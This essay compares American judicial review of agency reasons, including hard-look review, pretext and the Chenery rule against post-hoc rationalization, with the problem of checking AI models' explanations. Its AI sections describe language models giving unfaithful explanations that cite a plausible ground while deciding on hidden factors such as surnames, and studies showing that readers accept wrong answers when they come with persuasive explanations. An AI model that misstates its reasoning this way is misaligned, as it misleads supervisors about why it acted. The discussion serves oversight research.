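# Judicial review of agency reasons and pretext as models for evaluating AI justifications

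## What does it mean to review a reason rather than a decision?

In judicial review of agency action, courts decide whether a government body has used its powers lawfully. In the United States, much of this work is judging the agency's reasons. An agency has to explain why it acted, and a court will usually uphold the action if the explanation is adequate, even if the judges would have chosen differently. If the explanation is inadequate, the agency normally has to reconsider. Occasionally a court finds that the stated reason was not the real one, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when it rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. Supervisors of AI systems now face a related problem, because a system's explanation of what it did can be convincing and yet have little to do with why it did it.

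### What the Administrative Procedure Act lets a court do

An agency is a government body that makes rules or decides cases under powers given to it by a legislature. Congress created the first modern federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887 to regulate the railroads, and in 1946 it passed the Administrative Procedure Act to govern federal agencies generally. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) explains that the Act provides the default procedure for challenging an agency in court, unless another statute supersedes it. Under the definitions in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, an online text of the statute, a permit is a kind of license and the denial of one is an agency action. A builder can therefore sue under the Act if a federal agency denies a permit. Because the Act covers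 only federal bodies, a builder denied a permit by a city has to look to state or local law.

The most important provision here is section 706 of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, which requires a court to "set aside" what an agency has done if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or unlawful in some other way. Separate clauses cover agencies that violate the Constitution, exceed their powers or skip a required procedure. The court must review the "whole record," or the parts of it that the parties cite, and disregard errors that did no harm.

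How much freedom judges have depends on the kind of question. They decide for themselves what a statute means, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether herring fishermen could be made to pay up to $710 a day for government-approved observers on their boats. In the same opinion, the Court read the Administrative Procedure Act as requiring deference to agencies on facts and policy. A court therefore decides whether the fisheries statute allows the charge at all, but the agency decides whether observers should sail on half of all trips or a third, and the court mostly examines the agency's reasons for that choice.

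A reviewing court ordinarily considers only the administrative record, which consists of the documents and evidence the agency had before it when it decided, much as an appeals court considers only the evidence from the trial. The record might contain scientific studies and thousands of public comments for a pollution rule, or an application, an inspector's report and a letter for a refused permit.

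The U.S. Supreme Court's short opinion in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) illustrates the whole routine of reviewing an agency's reasons. In 1967, applicants asked the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who charters national banks, to let them open one in Hartsville, South Carolina. The Comptroller refused in a brief letter. The applicants asked him to reconsider, officials conducted a second field examination, and he refused again. In the new letter, he wrote that he could not reach a favorable conclusion on need, and he listed the deposits of five institutions already serving the area. A trial judge upheld the refusal, remarking that the Comptroller "may have erred" but had a substantial basis for his view. The appeals court thought the letters were too unclear to review and ordered a fresh trial, in which both sides would present new evidence and a judge would make independent findings.

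The Supreme Court called off the trial and told the lower courts to review the refusal using the existing file, without deciding for themselves whether Hartsville needed a bank. If the letters did not explain the refusal well enough, the courts were to get a fuller explanation from the Comptroller, by affidavit or testimony. The justices called the second letter "curt" but said it did give a reason, which was that the town had no economic room for another bank. The refusal had to "stand or fall" on that reason. If the file could not support it, the court was to cancel the refusal and return the application to the Comptroller.

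### Why judges do not simply decide the matter themselves

Judges hold back partly because they know less than the agency does. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a history of how American law has coped with expert government, Caputo (2026) describes records, reasons and disclosure as devices that let generalists supervise specialists without repeating their work. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted while deliberating on a technical emissions case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A judge who cannot model air pollution can still notice that the agency ignored its own data, or that its conclusion does not follow from its premises. But this kind of review is only a proxy for checking whether the decision is correct. Even when courts do look at substance, Caputo observes, they often ask whether a conclusion is plausible without settling whether it is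 correct.

The proxy also takes a lot of time and work to produce. A recent revision of the federal limit on fine particles in the air took three years to change one number, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. Caputo cites this as evidence that agencies now face too much procedure. This is a single example from a writer who wants reform, and it doesn't show whether the work produced a better limit.

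Judges' lack of expertise only partly explains this restraint. Even a judge with a doctorate in hydrology would face the objection that Congress gave the choice to somebody else. In *Loper Bright* the justices recalled that courts in the 1930s often treated an agency's findings of fact as binding if evidence supported them, on the theory that Congress could appoint an agent to make such findings conclusively. On this view, a court that decided the Hartsville application afresh would be taking over a job that the statute gave to the Comptroller.

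Reasons may also have an effect before any judge reads them. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) surveyed why law so often requires reasons. They argue that an official who knows an explanation is due takes more care and leans toward decisions that will be easy to defend. The losing party gets something definite to contest. A reason also tends to be broader than the decision it supports. An official who refuses one permit because the site floods has more or less committed to refusing the next one on a site that floods just as badly, and outsiders can hold the official to it. These effects all depend on the decision-maker caring about being caught in a mistake or inconsistency.

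### What happens when the agency loses

A court that finds the agency's reason inadequate normally remands the decision rather than issuing the permit or chartering the bank itself. Remanding sends the decision back to the agency to be explained properly or made again. Traditionally the court also vacates, or cancels, the decision, so it has no legal effect in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service estimates that federal courts have vacated probably tens of thousands of agency actions since 1946.

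Since 1970 courts have increasingly used a milder remedy, remand without vacatur, which leaves the faulty decision in force while the agency fixes it. The federal appeals court in Washington had used it in more than seventy cases by 2013, according to *Remand Without Vacatur* (2013), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure. The Conference accepted the practice where the agency can probably fix the fault, where cancelling the decision would be disruptive, or where cancelling it would hurt the challengers who won. For example, an environmental group that sues over a weak pollution limit would usually rather keep that limit for a year than have none. Critics reply that the remedy gives successful challengers nothing and reduces the agency's incentive to act. Courts sometimes restore that incentive by setting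 a deadline. One U.S. District Court gave the Department of Agriculture 120 days to fix an unlawful repeal, after which the court would vacate it.

Under the traditional view, a vacated rule is void for everyone. The Justice Department is now disputing this in an appeal pending in November 2026, arguing that judges should be able to block a rule only for the people or groups that sued. Raw Story's *Trump's new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force for years* (2026) describes the appeal, summarizing a Reuters report. The case concerns a regulation on surprise medical bills, parts of which an appeals court had struck down nationwide.

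Whatever the justices decide about that, a remand leaves the outcome open. The agency may change its mind or reach the same result with a better explanation. If the Hartsville applicants had gone on to win, they would have received a third review from an official who had already refused them twice.

### A good reason and a genuine reason

So far the question has been whether a reason is good enough to support the decision. A separate question is whether the reason is genuine, meaning that it played the part in the decision that the decision-maker says it played. People easily confuse the two because in ordinary life one sentence tends to answer both. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues draw a related distinction between an explanation, which identifies the factors that led to a decision, and a justification, which also says why the decision was right.

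A hypothetical case shows the difference between reviewing a reason and reviewing a decision. Dana Ruiz applies to a federal agency for a permit to build a boathouse on a protected shoreline. The permit officer refuses, writing that the site floods. The agency's file contains a flood survey. The refusal could have come about in four ways.

| | The survey supports the flood reason | The survey does not support it |
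|---|---|---|
| **Flooding was why the officer refused** | The survey puts the site under water most winters. The officer read it and refused. | The survey puts the neighboring plot under water. The officer misread it and refused in honest error. |
| **Something else was why** | The survey puts the site under water, but the officer never opened it. Ruiz had once filed a complaint against the officer, who wanted to refuse her something. | The survey clears the site. The officer knew that, and wrote "flooding" because a grudge would not look well in a letter. |

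A court that asks only whether the stated reason is good will send back the honest misreading and uphold the refusal by the officer who never opened the survey. That is sometimes tolerable. If the site is under water every winter, nobody should build a boathouse there, and the public is no worse off because the official who refused permission was spiteful.

Whether the officer's stated reason was genuine affects later decisions. Suppose Ruiz moves her boathouse to higher ground and applies again. An officer who cared about flooding will now grant the permit, but one with a grudge will find a problem with the access road. Other people can use a genuine reason to predict what the decision-maker will do when the facts change, which they can't do with a reason that merely makes this particular decision defensible. Ruiz also has a fair claim to a decision by somebody who isn't acting on a grudge.

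Real cases are often less clear-cut than those in the table. The officer may have read the survey and also resented Ruiz, and might have refused on either ground alone, or only on both together. If the letter gives flooding as the whole reason when the grudge was decisive, it is partly genuine. One could test this by asking whether the officer would have refused a stranger the same plot. But the file will seldom show this, since the agency compiles it and officials don't usually record their grudges. In *Camp v. Pitts* the justices accepted the Comptroller's letter as a sufficient indication of "the determinative reason". They had little reason to inquire further, and did not, since nothing in the opinion suggests that anyone had questioned the Comptroller's sincerity.

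### The same two questions about an AI

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, and has usually been trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many models write out some working, called the chain of thought, before they give a final answer. A user can also ask for an explanation after the answer has appeared. The model writes that explanation like anything else, by continuing the conversation, and it can easily produce a reason that suits the answer whether or not that reason helped produce it.

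Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what determined its answer. It corresponds to genuineness in the permit officer's letter. Unlike a later explanation, a chain of thought comes early enough to have shaped the answer, but it can still be unfaithful. In experiments, models have omitted from their reasoning a hint that had changed their answer.

A model in the permit officer's place might read Ruiz's application, refuse it and cite the flood survey. A supervisor can open the survey and check whether the site floods, which settles whether the reason is good. It is much harder to tell whether the survey had anything to do with the refusal. The deciding factor might have been the application's length, a surname, or some resemblance to refusals in the model's training data. An explanation can be unfaithful in this way without any grudge or wish to deceive, whereas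 in the usual picture of a pretext, somebody knows the real reason and hides it.

Often the supervisor cannot check even the survey. The model may be handling thousands of applications, or doing technical work that the supervisor could not do, and its explanation may be the only part the supervisor has time to read and can follow. The danger is that the supervisor then approves the explanation instead of the action. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations given to people affected by AI systems are well suited to only one of the purposes that reasons serve in law, which is to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. The other purposes rely on pressure that a human official feels and a machine does not.

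This argument comes from legal theory, not measurement, and it is most persuasive when a model writes its explanation after the answer is fixed. If a model works through its reasons first, they may well change its answer, so the claim that giving reasons cannot improve a machine's decision seems too strong in that case. But the worry about authority remains. A supervisor who reads a sensible paragraph about flooding will expect the model to approve boathouses on high ground, and may let it decide the next thousand applications alone. If the model was really responding to surnames, many of those decisions will be wrong, though each may come with a sensible explanation.

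## What does hard-look review check, and can a false reason pass it?

Congress did not define "arbitrary" or "capricious" in the Administrative Procedure Act. On a lenient reading, an agency would lose only if nobody could rationally have decided as it did. Around 1970, judges on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, began to ask for more. In *Greater Boston Television Corp. v. FCC* (1970), a dispute over a television license, Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that a court should step in when an agency has not really taken a "hard look" at the main problems before it. Lawyers now use "hard-look review" to mean the court's own scrutiny, a demanding form of arbitrary-and-capricious review in which the court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and linked the facts to its choice.

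The Supreme Court referred to "relevant factors" in *Overton Park* (1971) and set out the test in full in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983).

### The airbag case

In 1967 the Department of Transportation required seatbelts in every new car, but too few people wore them. The department therefore turned to passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. The two kinds were the airbag and the automatic seatbelt, which stays fastened to the door and moves into place by itself. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the department's car safety rules, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

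Over about 60 notices, officials imposed, amended, repealed, reimposed and again repealed the passive restraint requirement. For a while they let carmakers install an ignition interlock instead, which stopped a car from starting until the occupants buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred the agency from requiring or accepting it. In 1976 Secretary of Transportation William Coleman suspended the passive restraint requirement because he expected the public to resist, although he thought the devices were feasible and affordable. His successor, Brock Adams, disagreed within months and ordered passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts.

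In February 1981, a month after Ronald Reagan became president, a new secretary reopened the question, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA then repealed the requirement, and it had a serious argument for doing so. In 1977 it had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. By 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of cars, and owners would be able to detach most of those belts and leave them detached. The agency concluded that it could no longer predict a significant rise in belt use. It did not want to impose costs of about $1 billion for such an uncertain benefit, and it feared that an expensive failure would turn the public against safety rules in general.

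State Farm, a car insurer, challenged the repeal along with an insurers' association. All nine justices faulted the agency for not considering an airbag requirement, which was the obvious response if people would detach their belts, since NHTSA still considered airbags effective. "Not one sentence of its rulemaking statement discusses the airbags-only option," White wrote. The justices also agreed that the agency should have explained why it would not require a belt that owners couldn't detach. It had grouped that design with the unpopular interlock, although it had earlier accepted that people could easily escape from such a belt after a crash.

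The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. Surveys of Volkswagen Rabbits had found 34% of drivers using ordinary belts and 84% using automatic ones. The agency set these figures aside because the Rabbits with automatic belts also had interlocks and the people who chose to buy them were not typical. White accepted that weighing field studies was the agency's job but faulted it for overlooking inertia. Drivers have to remember to buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt, once reconnected, protects them on every trip until they detach it again. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, so there was reason to think many of them would benefit. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, found the agency's explanation "by no means a model" but adequate. The agency had expected a small increase in belt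 use and judged that it was not worth the money.

### Four ways to fail

The government had argued for something close to the lenient reading, under which minimal rationality would be enough. White rejected that argument and listed four grounds on which a rule would normally be arbitrary and capricious. A court could also overturn the refusal of Dana Ruiz's boathouse permit, the hypothetical case from the previous section, on any of these grounds.

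1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. The officer applies a law about protecting shorelines, and refuses because the boathouse would take business from a local marina.
2. The agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. Ruiz offered to build on stilts, and the officer's letter ignores the offer. NHTSA's silence about airbags was a failure of this kind.
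3. The agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence before it. The letter cites flooding, and the survey in the file puts the site well above the water.
4. The explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor the agency's expertise could account for it. The officer writes that the weight of the boathouse would raise the level of the lake.

White also called for considerable restraint, saying that a court should uphold even an unclear explanation if it can reasonably make out how the agency got from the facts to the decision.

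### When an agency changes its mind

In *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency need not give better reasons for changing a policy than for adopting a new one. Some appeals courts had read *State Farm*, which concerned a repeal, as requiring better reasons for a change. For years the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, had allowed a single passing expletive. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globe Awards, it announced that one expletive could be enough to make a broadcast indecent. It then found against Fox over live remarks by Cher and Nicole Richie at two music awards shows, but did not fine it. The appeals court wanted the Commission to explain why its original reasons no longer held and why the new rule was at least as good as the old one.

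Under *Fox*, an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and that there are good reasons for the new policy, which the statute must also permit. It does not have to persuade a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones. It must explain more fully in some cases, such as when the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or when people rely heavily on the old policy. The Commission also did not need a study proving that stray expletives harm children. Scalia contrasted this with *State Farm*, where the agency could readily have obtained data on seatbelts.

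Scalia also required the agency to believe that the new policy is better, but he wrote that "the conscious change of course adequately indicates" this belief. An agency therefore meets the condition by changing its policy on purpose, whatever its motive, so the condition does not test sincerity.

### How strict the test is now

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court used the test to block a major pollution rule. The Environmental Protection Agency had rejected a number of states' plans for limiting pollution that drifts across their borders, and had written a single federal plan to replace them. Courts then put 12 of those rejections on hold. According to the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2024), those 12 states accounted for over 70% of the emissions the federal plan was meant to address. The remaining states asked whether the same controls would still be cost-effective with so few participants.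 Commenters had raised this possibility before the EPA issued the rule, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The EPA had responded by adding a clause that kept the plan in force if states dropped out, but the clause did not explain why the controls would still make sense for the remaining states.

Justice Neil Gorsuch allowed that the EPA might have had an answer, but he wrote that "if there is an explanation, it does not appear in the final rule" (quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn, 2024). Five justices voted to suspend the plan while the litigation continued, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented with three others.

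The Court was much more forgiving the following year. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration had refused to authorize flavored e-cigarettes. Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, another law firm's commentary, calls this a "mass boilerplate denial" of millions of applications. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accused the agency of a "surprise switcheroo" for publishing guidance and then judging applicants by different criteria. The justices unanimously disagreed. The National Law Review, a legal news site, explains that they found the guidance too ambiguous and full of caveats to count as a firm position that the agency could have abandoned. They sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether any error by the agency had been harmless, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v.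 Wages and White Lion* (2025) reports.

*Seven County v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. Federal law required the Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, to study the environmental effects before approving it. Environmental groups and a Colorado county argued that the Board had failed to take a hard look, and the D.C. Circuit agreed that its study was too narrow. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, holding that the Board did not have to consider the effects of other projects separate in time and place from the railway (summarized in ELR, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the bedrock principle of review in such cases could be stated in one word, "Deference" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review*, 2025). He was writing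 about environmental studies, but *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, traces the deference to the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies far more widely.

Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that an agency is most vulnerable when it leaves a specific objection unanswered. The EPA lost, narrowly and at a preliminary stage, because it had published no answer to a gap its critics had identified. The other two agencies won when challengers disputed how an agency had read its own guidance or how widely it should have looked. An agency that wants to survive hard-look review should therefore answer every serious objection in writing, which a good drafter can do for almost any decision that the evidence leaves open.

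### Why passing does not show that a reason is genuine

The argument for this limit has two premises. The first is that a court applying the test examines the quality of an argument. A judge can tell from the agency's statement and the file that the agency overlooked airbags or contradicted a flood survey, without knowing anyone's motives. The test also bans reliance on improper factors, but the court ordinarily learns what the agency relied on from the agency itself. If an officer wants to protect the marina but writes about flooding, the written reasons contain no improper factor.

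The other premise, that a skilled writer can build a sound argument for a choice made on other grounds, holds only if the evidence supports that choice. If the survey clearly puts Ruiz's site above the water, no writer can soundly argue that it floods. But evidence often supports more than one decision. Coleman and Adams considered much the same technology and reached opposite conclusions about passive restraints within about a year, and each had a respectable case. The agency reversed itself again in 1981, and Rehnquist remarked that its changed view "seems to be related to the election of a new President", which he considered a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing costs and benefits. Yet the agency had defended the repeal with predictions about detachable belts. Rehnquist also wrote that it could still repeal the whole standard if it supplied a rational explanation.

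*Fox* is a clearer example because the policy survived. In a part of his opinion that only three other justices joined, Scalia acknowledged that "significant political pressure from Congress" had spurred the change. In its orders, the Commission wrote about how expletives offend and what children hear. Political pressure is not necessarily improper, and the commissioners may have believed all the reasons they published. But the Court could uphold the policy without finding out whether those reasons or the pressure had caused the change.

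If both premises hold, passing the test is weak evidence that a reason is genuine. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 100 agency reasons are genuine, and that courts uphold 90% of decisions with genuine reasons and 75% of those with false ones. Then 72 genuine reasons and 15 false ones pass, so about 83% of the reasons that pass are genuine, compared with 80% before review. The test is informative only to the extent that false reasons fail more often than genuine ones. False reasons might not fail more often, because an officer hiding a grudge has more motive than an honest one to check the survey carefully. In the census case, the Supreme Court found the government's choice supportable on the evidence but still rejected its stated reason as a pretext.

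Defenders of hard-look review can reply that it limits which decisions officials can defend, whatever their motives. An officer who dislikes Ruiz can refuse her only if the file offers a plausible objection, so a plainly dry site protects her. *State Farm* gives this reply some support. Whatever the agency's motive, it could not justify the repeal to the Court. The U.S. Department of Justice later told the justices that the Secretary had gone on to require passive restraints, phased in from September 1986. This doesn't prove that the ruling caused the new rule, since the Secretary could have tried to repeal the old one again with better arguments. But the ruling did stop the agency from getting the repeal it wanted with the explanation it had given.

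The reply is convincing where the evidence points one way but much less so for close calls, and the deference in *Seven County* leaves more decisions in that category. An officer who handles a hundred borderline sites could refuse every enemy and approve every friend, and each refusal would pass if a court reviewed it in isolation.

### Do people accept wrong answers more often when an AI explains them?

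Even this limited protection depends on a reader who can tell a good argument from a bad one. In *State Farm*, insurers paid lawyers to search for the option that the agency had ignored, and the judges had the whole file. A person checking a language model's answer may have a minute or two and nobody arguing the other side. Several recent experiments tested whether people in that position noticed that an answer was wrong, not whether they could tell if the reasons given for it were genuine.

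In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers produced Theta's explanations by asking ChatGPT why the correct answer was correct and, separately, why the incorrect answer was correct. They found internal contradictions in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and the other nine were consistent arguments for a false answer.

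When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, people agreed with it 82.8% of the time if they saw an explanation and 78.2% if they saw only the answer. Agreement was high partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Readers also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a seven-point scale. They rated responses with an explanation and no sources almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 on average) or wrong (5.51).

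In Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues' *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change how often people were right, but they did affect how often people followed the AI. The neutral version produced the clearest increase. The extremely persuasive version had less effect, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing. In an unplanned further analysis, the researchers found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong AI predictions.

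A smaller experiment comes closer to the situation of a lawyer defending somebody else's decision. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that they probably could not solve themselves. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. One group also saw explanations written afterwards by a different model, which had been told to argue that the answer was correct. These explanations could not have recorded how the first model reached its answers, but readers who saw them judged 66.0% of all answers to be correct, compared with 57.3% among readers who saw no explanation.

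Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures are less clear-cut. The accuracy they report implies that the one-sided explanation raised readers' acceptance of wrong answers from about 53% to 58%, and raised their acceptance of right answers more, from about 61% to 75%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3%, when there was no explanation. With 25 people in each group, the five-point difference on wrong answers could easily be chance.

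Obvious flaws in reasoning may not stop readers from trusting it either. In *Critical or Compliant*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) introduced omissions, contradictions and invented details into AI reasoning about moral situations and showed it to 800 people. Participants often trusted the flawed reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion, and a confident tone made them less likely to scrutinize it.

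### Where explanations helped

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised people's agreement with the AI's correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, a bigger change than they made to agreement with its wrong answers. If those rates held for a more accurate system, explanations would improve people's overall results whenever the AI was right more than about 30% of the time. A model that is nearly always right could therefore be more useful with explanations, even though people would catch fewer of its remaining mistakes. That may suit somebody looking up a fact, but it doesn't suit a supervisor whose job is to catch the mistakes.

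Readers accepted fewer wrong answers when they had something to weigh against the argument. Adding links to sources, with no explanation, cut agreement with Theta's wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Palod and colleagues had one group read arguments both for and against each answer, and those readers accepted about 47% of the wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group. Presenting both sides is a crude version of what opposing lawyers do for a judge, and it deserves a larger trial.

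Expertise may also matter. A review of research on medical AI, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that readers found highly reassuring.

Better presentation is a less certain remedy. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) split a model's reasoning into self-contained steps that a reader could check and correct one at a time. Users rated this format as more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning. These ratings should be treated with caution because Theta's readers gave high ratings to justifications for wrong answers.

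Some readers go further and believe an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine interpreted at least some of its explanations this way. The step-by-step layout convinced some of them. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed, and one said ChatGPT was just "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

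## Why may a lawyer not supply a better reason afterwards?

Hard-look review would catch much less if an agency could improve its reasons after somebody sued. Suppose the permit officer cites flooding to refuse Dana Ruiz's boathouse, but the survey shows a dry site. While preparing for court, the agency's lawyer finds that terns nest on the plot. The terns may be an excellent reason to refuse a boathouse, but an American court will not uphold the refusal on that ground, because it judges the decision by the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Lawyers call a reason like the terns a post-hoc rationalization, which is a reason given after a decision in order to defend it, whether or not it influenced the decision. The contemporaneous-reasons rule, which excludes such reasons, comes from a dispute over shares in a utility company.

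### The Chenery shares

In 1937 the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, filed a plan to reorganize under a new federal statute. The Securities and Exchange Commission could approve a plan only if it was "fair and equitable". While the Commission considered a series of plans, C. T. Chenery and other officers and directors bought 12,407 of the company's 159,269 preferred shares through brokers. They admitted that they did so to protect their interests in the company. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have a book value of about $1.16 million after the reorganization.

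The Commission found no fraud and accepted that "honesty, full disclosure, and purchase at a fair price" marked the purchases. But it refused to let the managers exchange these shares for stock in the new company, as the other preferred shareholders could. The managers had to give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest. The Commission based its decision on the managers' duty of fair dealing to shareholders, and wrote that it was merely applying principles that courts had already laid down.

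In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts had laid down no general principle against officers and directors buying their own company's stock. The Commission's lawyers offered a different ground for its order. They argued that managers control the timing and course of a reorganization, and that the Commission knew from long experience how much this mattered. Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that the Commission had broad power to deal with such dangers. But it had not relied on its experience when it issued the order, and he wrote that a court must judge its action "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

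An appeals court will usually uphold a trial judge's correct result even if the judge reached it for the wrong reason, since sending the case back would waste time. Frankfurter explained why agencies are different by comparing them to juries. If a result depends on a fact that only a jury may find and no jury has found, the appeals court cannot find it instead. Congress had likewise left it to the Commission to decide whether managers should trade during a reorganization, so judges who adopted the lawyers' answer would be making that policy themselves.

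Justice Hugo Black, dissenting with two others, thought the Commission's reasons were already clear enough. He wrote that the Court could "require the Commission to use more words", but he found it hard to imagine how those words could make its purpose clearer.

In February 1945 the Commission confirmed its treatment of the shares, with a longer explanation. It took no new evidence, as the federal appeals court in Washington noted in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. This time the Commission relied on the statute and its own experience. It reasoned that managers in a reorganization could influence dividends, accounts and the timing of the plan, so they could depress the share price and buy cheaply. Because their intentions would be almost impossible to prove, the Commission denied them the profit even if they had acted in good faith.

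The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. Justice Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent from the 1943 ruling, wrote for the Court that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". It was entitled to do so because the 1943 ruling had rejected the Commission's first reason without deciding whether another could support the same result. Justice Robert Jackson, joined by Frankfurter, objected that no law had forbidden the purchases. He also mocked the majority for deferring to the Commission's experience with a problem it had never faced.

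The ground that succeeded in 1947 was close to the one the lawyers had offered in 1943, but the Commission itself had now adopted it as the basis of a new decision. The commissioners may have reconsidered with open minds, or may have wanted a better defense for a result they had already chosen. Courts applying the rule accept the new order either way, so an agency can turn a late reason into a contemporaneous one by deciding again.

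### Explaining an old reason or adding a new one

An agency can sometimes explain its original reason more fully instead of deciding again, but it may not add a new reason when it does so. The leading example of this distinction is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2012 the department created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a program for people who had come to the United States as children and had no legal status. They could apply for a two-year, renewable promise that the government would not deport them, which also made them eligible for work permits and some federal benefits. About 700,000 people took part. The Fifth Circuit later blocked a similar program for parents, objecting to the benefits it would give millions of people.

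In September 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions advised the department that DACA had the same legal defects. The next day Acting Secretary Elaine Duke issued a memo ending the program. She summarized the court rulings and Sessions's letter but gave no further argument. In April 2018 a trial court in Washington found this explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to issue a fuller one.

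Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, replied in June. She wrote that she "declined to disturb" Duke's decision, and gave three reasons for thinking it sound:

- DACA was illegal, as Sessions had concluded.
- Even if it was legal, there were serious doubts about it, and the department should avoid legally questionable policies.
- It was bad policy. Congress should decide on relief for such a large group, officials should judge cases individually, and the government should send a message that it enforces immigration law.

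Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the trial court had given the department a choice. It could explain its 2017 reasoning more fully, or it could make a new decision for new reasons and follow whatever procedures that required. Since Nielsen had left the old decision in place, she could only elaborate on Duke's reasons. Roberts compared the two memos and found that only illegality appeared in both. Duke's memo did not include the policy arguments or legal doubt. Roberts treated doubt as a separate reason from illegality, because an agency might choose to live with doubt but presumably has to do something about an illegal program.

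The same distinction would apply to the boathouse. The officer who wrote "the site floods" could later explain which survey readings she had relied on. She could not add the terns as a reason, and under Roberts's reasoning she probably could not weaken her claim to "the site might flood".

The Court then judged Duke's memo on its own, and it failed hard-look review. Sessions's legal objection concerned the benefits, but Duke had not considered ending the benefits while keeping the promise not to deport. Roberts compared this to the airbag case, in which the agency had dropped a whole requirement because of a problem with automatic seatbelts. Duke had also ignored the people who had started degrees, careers and businesses in reliance on the program. In *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, Eidelson (2020) notes that he co-wrote a brief for some of the challengers and that Roberts's approach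 closely tracks it. He also defends the Court's refusal to consider Nielsen's new reasons.

### Kavanaugh's objection

Justice Brett Kavanaugh would have considered Nielsen's memo. In his view, the rule against later reasons covers arguments that lawyers make in litigation and reasons that judges invent, but not an official explanation from the head of the agency. He quoted an earlier opinion by Judge Merrick Garland, who wrote that the rule "is not a time barrier". Kavanaugh allowed that courts might be stricter when an agency had decided an individual's case, but DACA was a general policy with continuing effects. He also thought it made little sense to exclude a cabinet secretary's explanation and then send the case back so that the same department could provide one. He wrote that the department could probably relabel Nielsen's memo as a new decision, so the only practical effect would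 be delay.

Roberts replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". Earlier cases had rejected late affidavits from officials as well as late arguments from lawyers.

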